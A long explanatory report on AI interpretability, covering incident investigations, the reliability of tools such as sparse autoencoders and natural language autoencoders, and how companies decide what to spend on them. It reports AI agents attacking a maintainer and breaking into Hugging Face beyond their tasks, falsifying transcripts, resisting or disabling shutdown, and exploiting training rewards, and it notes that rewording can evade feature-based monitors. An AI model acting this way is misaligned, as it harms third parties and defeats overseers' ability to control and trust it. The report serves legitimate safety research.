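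Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the attack using the model's full written reasoning, its answers to questions and edited reruns. In long exercises, a model often has to continue from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

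The researchers also collected the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file containing instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. AISI concluded that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, much as Anthropic had concluded from its own incidents.

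Black-box methods were therefore enough to identify the main problem, but they depended on a model that wrote down its reasoning and a developer that let AISI read all of it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that both the reasoning and the answers came from the model under investigation, so it is unclear how anyone could verify them. Internal analysis is an obvious way to try, but Anthropic's results from its own incidents suggest that current tools can offer only weak confirmation.

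### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Outside investigators would have needed OpenAI's help to read the agents' activations.

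To explore a possible cause, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack. A model could complete the task only by breaking into an internal software server, reaching the internet from there and stealing a private dataset from an imitation of Hugging Face. None of the current Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked the imitation site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked it in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%).

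This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating during training can make such attacks more likely, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI's agents acted as they did. OpenAI could investigate the same explanation by comparing activations in models with different training histories, but it would take less work to start by counting how often its training had rewarded cheating.

### Selection and independent checks

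Most of these accounts come from developers describing their own models, and the developers chose which cases to publish. If a team used an NLA on 40 puzzling transcripts and wrote about the three with satisfying explanations, readers would see only the three successes. It would help a great deal if developers also published the number of attempts, as Anthropic did for circuit tracing, but few do.

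Hindsight creates a bias in the opposite direction. Once a report has identified mismatched languages in the training data, it is easy to think of a program that would have found them, but an investigator who starts with a strange transcript has many possible searches to choose from. A fair comparison would give two teams the same fault, let only one use tools that inspect the model's internals, and record how long each took to find the cause.

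A finding is best corroborated when someone can check it without trusting the tool that produced it. The mismatched training examples were checked this way, although by Anthropic's own staff. The account of biased reasoning has outside support, since AISI reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in a separate incident. The two organisations worked closely and discussed their findings, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. AISI's investigation also doesn't corroborate the NLA results, because it relied on the model's text and actions.

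Outsiders would find those NLA results hard to reproduce. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident, so anyone can examine the model's reasoning, but reading its activations requires the weights. METR may be able to check more. It has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters.

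Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access for an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. Reviewers with this level of access can judge whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't discover that it left out an important transcript.

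On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to bring their researchers into the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements in detail. Only Goodfire's assignment is explicitly devoted to model internals. Its researchers will monitor training runs, look for the causes of faults and work on alignment. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

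This arrangement could test interpretability better than work on a finished model can, because OpenAI could still change the training when Goodfire found a problem. It is less suited to independent evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Apollo's terms are closer to an auditor's. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

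## Doubts about whether the explanations are true, and what they imply for use

Anthropic's investigators trusted behavioural tests more than the text of their natural language autoencoder (NLA), because that text might not describe what the model had computed. Critics of interpretability often combine this doubt about whether the explanations are true with a separate doubt about whether the tools are useful. Evidence for one doubt is not automatically evidence for the other, and there are cases where both are justified, only the first, only the second, or neither.

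The NLA's account of why Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages was true and useful, since it led Anthropic to faulty training examples that engineers could repair. OpenAI's description of the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark also appears true, but it is hard to think of a product decision that would depend on it. Google's probes for cyberattack requests are useful, although nobody has explained why they work.

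An explanation can also be false and harmful. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give the example of a safety auditor that reads the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). When a user asks about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features describe pathogens and the auditor blocks the request. After a small change in wording, the strongest features describe workplace culture and the auditor allows the request.

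How much truth matters depends on the use.

| Use | What the developer has to establish |
|---|---|
| Flagging a request or transcript for review | Error rates on realistic cases |
| Suggesting where to look for a fault | Enough correct suggestions to repay the checking |
| Changing behaviour by steering or editing | That the change works, and what else it affects |
| Stating why a model did something | Faithfulness: the explanation matches the computation |
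| Certifying that a model has no hidden aim | Faithfulness and completeness: the explanation also leaves out nothing that could produce such an aim |

A developer can test the first three uses by their results. Even then, an unexplained tool is risky because nobody can predict when it will stop working. For example, steering that corrected a web agent's invented actions became much less effective when the researchers reformatted the prompt.

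### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

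*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in AI research, in which a standard analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The simplest example is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights still produce features that look interpretable.

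One of the paper's own experiments tested BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer. But the researchers could not statistically distinguish these probes' accuracy from that of probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers trended in the real model's favour.

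A probe can predict a review's sentiment from the activations of a random network because those activations still depend on the words in the review. Random weights turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different lists of numbers, and the probe can learn which lists go with which label. A probe's success on BERT is therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised networks and calculate

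p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold. With 100 random networks, p can fall to about 0.01. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or randomise only some layers, depending on which alternative they want to rule out.

Some findings pass the test. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations for their names. The model's token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers kept it significantly higher. The model had evidently learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contained.

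This problem mainly weakens claims about what a model has learned or knows. If a company tells a regulator that its model represents deception because a probe can detect it, the regulator should ask how well the probe does on a randomised copy of the model. A monitor that catches harmful requests in realistic tests still works even if one built on a random network does equally well, but the company would then have good reason to try a simple classifier that reads only the words.

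Tests of a tool's usefulness still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if researchers leave out random comparisons and margins of error. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses for later testing.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Random controls don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals X.

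Suppose a researcher tests possible circuits by setting every node outside the circuit to 0. A circuit containing only node A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only node B. The researcher can't choose between them by picking the smaller one, because they are the same size.

A different experiment can distinguish between the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The matching experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

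An engineer who stopped at the first test might conclude that A was responsible for a dangerous behaviour and disable A. The behaviour would continue because B would still carry the signal. Large models have this kind of redundancy too, and when researchers delete a component, they sometimes find that others compensate. It is obvious which experiments to run in the tiny network, but in a large model the backup pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which experiment would reveal it.

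Doubt about whether an explanation is true does limited damage to a repair, because the engineer can check whether the behaviour has stopped and try again. It matters more for an incident report that names one cause, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence. It matters most for certification, because finding a harmless explanation gives no assurance if a harmful one also fits the results.

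### Explanations that change with the wording

SAEs add another source of error because their features come from a second network that only approximates the original model. Transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward block, have the same problem. Ladner and Althoff, of the Technical University of Munich, tested how stable the features of these networks are when a sentence is reworded.

The study used five small open models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B. The mildest change to a sentence replaced one word with a synonym from a dictionary database, and the largest had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. The study then compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one.

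At the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the overlap was 0.27 after one synonym swap, or eight or nine shared features out of 20, and 0.05 after a full rephrasing, or about two. The paper's headline reductions of 73% and 95% come from these figures, but this SAE was the most fragile of the nine stand-ins. At the worst layer of Gemma 2 2B's SAE, the overlap was 0.62 after a synonym swap and 0.33 after a full rephrasing, or about 15 and 10 shared features.

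Despite the paper's title, its formal results don't prove that interpretability must fail. They put guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the model near a given sentence. Ladner and Althoff take the activations for many reworded versions of the sentence and construct a region that contains all of them. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model in that region if, for every activation h inside it,

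largest difference between any number in h and the matching number in SAE(h) ≤ δ

A transcoder's output is compared with the output of the feed-forward block. Verification software calculates a value of δ that the mismatch cannot exceed for any activation in the region. A separate search for bad cases finds a mismatch that does occur, so the worst possible mismatch lies between these two values.

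The guarantee applies to one layer at a time and only inside the chosen region. The researchers built each region from sampled activations, so a rewording they hadn't sampled could fall outside it. The region also includes points between the samples that may not correspond to any real sentence, which can make the limit higher than necessary.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the software certified that the SAE's mismatch was below 1. That bound may not be small, since rewording a sentence changed the model's own activations by a similar amount. The certified bound was higher in later layers. The search for bad cases also found larger mismatches there, so the increase wasn't only due to looser bounds.

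Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE to reduce the certified limit, which fell by about 90%. Retraining also cut the average number of features the SAE used at a time by 81%, to 13.9, which makes it easier to read. But they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording.

Some feature readings may have changed because GPT-2's own computation changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, and a faithful tool should show different features when the model computes something different. The synonyms may also have changed the meaning of some sentences. The experiments therefore show that feature readings are fragile, but not that every changed reading is false.

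Fragility matters most for a monitor that depends on particular features, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until those features disappear. The developer can measure this weakness by adding paraphrases to the test set, and should test probes the same way. When debugging, an engineer can reword a transcript several ways, rerun it, and see which features persist.

The obstacles to certification are much larger. The method can't yet verify even GPT-2 from end to end. The layer-6 regions, for example, are about five times too small to connect with the layers around them. Ladner and Althoff also acknowledge that a perfectly faithful stand-in could lack a feature for a dangerous concept, so an auditor would never see it.

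### False details in NLA explanations

NLAs produce readable text, which makes their mistakes easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model read the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations, extract checkable claims about the input, and judge whether each was true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant as training continued.

The NLA was better at identifying themes than details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it generated a claim that the text referred to a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The subject was right, but the passage didn't mention that chronicle.

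This is why the researchers rely on recurring themes and check specific claims against the transcript. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Before relying on an important finding, they try to confirm it with another method, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data.

The researchers also tried to use the NLA's second half, which rebuilds the activation from the text, to check whether claims in the text were true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

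All these checks concern claims about the input, which a reader can verify. A safety team is usually more interested in claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test or intends to deceive someone, and there is no known answer to check those against. The part of the NLA that writes explanations is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Its training also began with descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these introduced unknown biases.

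The researchers found an indirect way to check the NLA's explanations for evaluation awareness. They made the test prompts more realistic and also steered the model towards or away from recognising a test, and the NLA's references to testing generally changed in the expected direction. The NLA flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. These results support using the NLA to compare sets of transcripts, but not reading a rate of 20% as a 20% belief that the situation is a test.

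In the experiment where Opus 4.6 chose even numbers to earn a reward, small changes to the prompt greatly altered how often the model did this, and the effect apparently couldn't be reproduced with the public version. The steering result may therefore not hold outside that narrow setting.

False details in an explanation do little harm when it leads to an independent check, as happened with the faulty language data. They do more harm in an incident report that attributes a motive to the model, because there may be no other evidence to check the motive against. The absence of a hidden aim from an NLA's explanations is poor evidence that the model has none. For example, a model trained to misbehave on a secret trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

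### The case that interpretability has not paid off

Some critics go further and argue that the field has little practical value. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 against almost every reason then given for expecting interpretability to reduce the risks from AI. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the best-known later case in May 2025, in the AI Frontiers essay that called the returns "roughly nonexistent". They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had written a month earlier about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

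Hendrycks and Hiscott give several reasons to doubt that the explanations are true. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a kilobyte of explanation, about a billionth as much. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite explanations that failed when conditions changed. In one study, researchers thought they had found what a BERT neuron responded to, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

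The compression argument is a strong objection to using explanations for certification, which must cover unusual cases, but a much weaker objection to using them for debugging. Anthropic traced the language fault without summarising everything Opus 4.6 computes, because it needed only one good hypothesis about one behaviour. Later work on circuits mostly supports the doubts about complete explanations. OpenAI obtained very small circuits only for simple tasks, in models that needed at least 100 times as much computing as ordinary ones.

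Their other premises concern usefulness. The main one was that SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and later comparisons have mostly supported it. But the conclusion that interpretability has had no returns is now too broad if the term includes all work on a model's internals. Google has deployed probes against misuse, and Anthropic's tests suggest that a probe can make a monitor several times cheaper.

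Hendrycks and Hiscott could reasonably count those probes in their favour, because they recommended representation engineering, and a probe likewise reads a pattern spread across many neurons. But Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, so he has a stake in the recommendation. The method's record is also mixed. Steering can suppress a model's awareness of a test, but in the AxBench comparison it was far worse than a written prompt at introducing a concept. The evidence since May 2025 supports their preference for simple methods over circuits better than it supports their dismissal of the whole field.

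### Interpretability as one imperfect safeguard

Neel Nanda took a middle position in 2025. He had come to think that researchers hold interpretability to a lower standard than black-box testing when they argue that only interpretability could expose a deceptive AI. Many researchers had argued this, and Nanda once agreed, on the grounds that a deceptive AI could give its testers whatever answers they wanted but could much less easily fake its internal computation. However, tools that read activations also make errors, and researchers cannot be sure that they have found everything that matters.

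Nanda therefore expected neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people, and suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble cases involving a deceptive system more capable than any the developer could safely experiment with.

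On this view, interpretability is still worth using alongside other methods, especially if it makes different mistakes. In one small example, the errors of Anthropic's probe and text classifier overlapped less than those of two language models. A developer can measure that overlap without knowing why the probe works. Nanda also thought reading a model's written reasoning was probably easier to use in the near term, and was unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might eventually discover about model internals.

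### Whether chasing metrics sacrifices understanding

In late 2025, Nanda's team adopted a programme of judging interpretability by its results on measurable tasks. Yogesh's *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if explanations can be useful without being true, researchers may stop looking for true ones. In principle, researchers can track both whether they have learned something real about a model and whether a chosen number has improved. Yogesh expects them to end up prioritising the number, because its improvement is easier to recognise as progress.

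Researchers would then use extra resources to work with activations, do worse on the chosen metric than black-box methods that need fewer resources, and drop the lines of research that might have explained something. Yogesh would prefer them to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

A company has little reason to object to judging interpretability tools by cost and results, and it should use a black-box method if that does better. Researchers have a stronger reason to object. Most practical benchmarks reward tools for detecting known problems, which a probe can do without explaining anything. If researchers keep only the methods that do best on these benchmarks, they may never develop the faithful and complete explanations that certification would need.

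Yogesh uses the NLA as the main example and thinks it may fail both as a mechanistic explanation and as a practical tool. It offers no mechanistic account, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given phrase, and it might invent the very thoughts that a safety team is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. NLAs have often been wrong in detail so far, but they have sometimes been useful. They helped auditors find the cause of a planted flaw and led Anthropic to a real fault in its data. On this evidence, Yogesh is too pessimistic about their practical value.

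### Whether neurons are already readable

The latest dispute is over whether complete explanations are as far away as most researchers believe. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable. Researchers built SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they usually explained by superposition. Cammarata, who helped produce some of the original evidence for that view at OpenAI, now thinks he and others misread it.

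A famous neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape common to both. Researchers had also found almost no neurons they could interpret in the network's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

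For language models, the essay proposes that neurons grow by branching into related subjects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the first and last examples might think they were unrelated.

Cammarata's preliminary figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Each neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction, and the essay calls these two directions poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model. The new figures depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata advises against treating them as precise.

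A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. It compares them with random directions, the kind of control needed to address the dead-salmon problem. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in an optimistic answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

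Other researchers have been less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his view that the work uses the word "readable" too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation.

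Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. An engineer can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model combines that neuron with thousands of others to choose an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much such combinations matter is an open question, and says the problem is not fully solved.

If the essay is right, developers could avoid one of the problems that Ladner and Althoff measured, because a neuron is part of the model and not a stand-in that might behave differently. The description of the neuron could still be wrong. Developers could also save the cost of training an SAE. They would still be far from certification, since 2–4% of poles is 20,000 to 40,000 in every million, and a hidden aim might depend on any of them or on a combination of neurons that look harmless individually. The relevant test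 for fault-finding is whether engineers with neuron descriptions find faults sooner than engineers without them, which the percentage of readable neurons doesn't measure.

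## How to decide whether the analysis is worth doing

Few of the comparisons that would settle interpretability's value exist. For example, nobody has yet timed engineers working with and without neuron descriptions. Developers still have to decide how much to spend on interpretability. Several of the largest AI companies have made or revised that decision since 2025, and they know more than outsiders about which of their own projects failed.

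### What AI companies have chosen

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued for long-term investment. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would very probably find problems such as lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. A developer would scan the model, train it to correct the problems, and scan it again. Amodei would bet strongly on having such a tool within five to ten years, but he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore saw a race between interpretability and model capabilities. He urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability, and governments to restrict chip exports to China to give the field more time. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

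Amodei admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that the gap is still wide, since the company audited Claude Mythos 5 without foreseeing how badly the model would behave that summer. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause also gives researchers time, even if the tools improve more slowly than Amodei predicted.

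*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising when they were being tested, so the team now had real cases to study. Near-complete reverse-engineering still looked far out of reach, and the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team also thought that human-level AI might arrive fairly soon. It couldn't rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with more time and money, but its main argument for the new approach was that it seemed more likely to help.

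The team calls its rule of trying simple methods first "method minimalism". The rule still allows a complicated method if it does better on a task that matters.

The rule leaves some room for exploration. Researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks, stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. They can then choose a measurable task that suits their insight, or extend the period once if they can't find one. The team accepts looser limits for Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which uses such tasks mainly as a final check and has been unusually successful at open-ended work.

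Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Those two bets can have the same average payoff. For example, a 1% chance of a $10 billion benefit and a 50% chance of a $200 million benefit are both worth $100 million on average. The change therefore depends on Nanda's judgement that the ambitious version had become too unlikely and would probably come too late to matter.

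Anthropic's team later moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and finding the causes of bad behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey gives two main reasons for the shift. The first is a worry that written reasoning will become less informative as models improve. Besides Anthropic's own results, Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second is demand from incident investigations, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

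DeepMind recommended reading a model's written reasoning because this took little effort and worked well in 2025. If it works less well each year, analyzing the model's internals becomes more valuable by comparison, even if the tools for doing so don't improve.

OpenAI became interested in buying this expertise after its AI agents caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership while staff were trying to understand the breaches.

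### Why spending shows belief and not value

If OpenAI paid $5 billion for Goodfire, that would show it expected a great deal from the company, but not that Goodfire's tools find faults. A buyer may also be paying for scarce staff, for methods that don't exist yet, or to keep a rival from getting either. Extensive research effort doesn't show that a method is useful either. Researchers worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for years, and DeepMind's team later concluded that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

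A lab's decision to spend less on interpretability is no better evidence of its value than a decision to spend more. DeepMind's team chooses projects partly by asking what it can do better than other groups, and its members disagree about how much basic research to do. Commercial interests also influence labs' decisions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Nanda runs an interpretability team, so his view that the field is probably too popular relative to other safety research goes against his own interests and deserves some extra weight. But it is still an opinion, and a company can learn more by asking specific questions about its own product.

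### Could the result change a decision?

Before commissioning an analysis, a company can write down what it would do after an alarming result and after a reassuring one. If the two answers are the same, it can save the money. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 despite finding that the model represented some of its actions as transgressive.

This test is too strict for exploratory searches, because nobody can list the possible decisions before knowing what the search will find. A company can set aside a separate budget for those searches, with a time limit like DeepMind's. The test can also miss decisions about whether to use AI at all. Amodei notes that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. A good enough explanation could let lenders use these models, but it would have to be faithful to the model's computation, which is seldom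 possible to confirm with current tools.

### Has a cheaper method failed?

DeepMind's best example of a simple method that succeeded is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems and was warned that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like resistance to human control, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the project without analysing the model's internals.

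Sometimes a company already has a cheap method but isn't using it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach, which concluded that the company's monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running, so the obvious first step for that incident was to turn it on.

However, a company that waits for a cheap method to fail may not notice when it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate of 0% looked like a success until researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. In the Hugging Face case, the research group METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Building an alternative also takes time, which a company won't have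 during an incident. The company should therefore test the cheap method on planted faults, and begin work on a second method if it does badly.

### Is there access to the weights?

The analysis isn't worth pursuing for most companies that rent a model over the internet, because they can't examine its internals. Even a leading laboratory can't examine a rival's model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the instruction that had worked on Gemini. DeepMind's team couldn't investigate because the models are closed.

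Even a model's owner can be unable to query it. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. A developer that expects to investigate incidents needs a plan for keeping every model, including experimental ones, available afterwards.

A company has some choice about access, because it can switch to a model with published weights or run a small open model alongside the rented one, as Rakuten does. But if the open model is worse at the product's main job, the company could easily lose more than the analysis is worth.

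### Can the answer be checked?

A finding is safer to act on when somebody can confirm it without the tool that produced it. The tool can still be useful when such a check exists, because checking a finding is often much easier than searching for one. Once the natural language autoencoder (NLA) had pointed to a language mismatch, an engineer could confirm it by reading a few training examples. Finding those examples with no hint could have taken far longer.

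If a company ran only analyses whose results it could check, it would have to skip some of the most important questions, such as whether a model intends harm. A worrying result on one of those questions can justify further tests or a delay, but the company shouldn't treat it as an established fact.

A check can also be too narrow. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from model editing. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that they had replaced one fact with another. Later work found that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added an association with Rome strong enough to override other facts, including the original one. Whether an edit deletes knowledge or only suppresses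 it matters to a developer that wants to publish a model's weights without its knowledge of biological weapons, because an attacker can recover suppressed knowledge more easily.

### How costly is a missed fault?

The more harm a fault would do, the more a given improvement in detection is worth. A chatbot that recommends films probably doesn't justify an audit of its internals, whereas an agent that can move a bank's money might. But high stakes don't make a weak tool any better, and they raise the value of extra red-teaming just as much.

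They also make false reassurance more dangerous. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment", but Nanda adds that "failure to do so tells us little". If managers cancel other tests because the internal analysis found nothing, the analysis could make a bad release more likely.

### Will the tool be reused, and will it survive an update?

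A tool's fixed cost is easier to justify when the tool will be used many times. A probe can check every request for months, while a circuit graph explains the answer to one prompt. A company should count only the uses it has already planned, because imagined future uses can justify almost any tool. It should also consider how complicated the tool is. DeepMind's team warns that each layer of complexity adds another setting to choose, more code and more places for bugs, and that nobody will use a tool that is too complicated.

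A tool that stops working after the next model update has few chances to justify its cost, so a company that updates its model every month should prefer tools that are cheap to refit. A short lifespan matters less when a single use is very valuable. For example, an NLA that helped explain one serious incident might be worth its cost even if the developer never used it again.

### A worked calculation

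Several of these questions can go into one calculation of what economists call the value of information. Suppose a release has a probability p of containing a serious fault, which would cost L if nobody caught it. The existing tests catch a share d₁ of such faults, and adding internal analysis raises this to d₂. The analysis also raises false alarms on a share f of sound releases, each costing C in delay and extra work. Then

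net gain per release = p × (d₂ − d₁) × L − (1 − p) × f × C

If a release has a 2% chance of a fault costing $50 million, and internal analysis raises detection from 70% to 80%, the expected gain is 0.02 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $100,000. If 5% of sound releases produce a false alarm costing $1 million, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $49,000. That leaves an expected gain of $51,000 per release.

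A company that buys a $200,000 tool therefore loses $149,000 if it uses the tool on only one release, but gains $55,000 if it uses it on five. It breaks even on the fourth release.

This example leaves out several costs. If the company had to spend $60,000 adapting the tool to each new model, it would lose money on every release. The formula also assumes that every correct alarm prevents the whole loss. If managers ignored half of all alarms, both the gain and the cost of false alarms would halve, leaving $25,500 per release, and the tool would need eight releases to pay for itself.

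The comparison should also include the best alternative. Suppose spending the same $200,000 on more behavioural tests would raise detection to 78%, with as many false alarms. The internal analysis would then catch only two more faults in every 100 than the extra tests would, a gain worth $20,000 per release.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Net gain per release | Total over five releases, after paying $200,000 |
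|---|---|---|
| None | $51,000 | $55,000 |
| 1% of releases have a serious fault | $500 | −$197,500 |
| 4% of releases have a serious fault | $152,000 | $560,000 |
| Analysis raises detection only to 75% | $1,000 | −$195,000 |
| Existing tests catch only 60% of faults | $151,000 | $555,000 |
| A missed fault costs $500 million | $951,000 | $4,555,000 |
| 10% of sound releases produce a false alarm | $2,000 | −$190,000 |
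| Each false alarm costs $20,000 | $99,020 | $295,100 |

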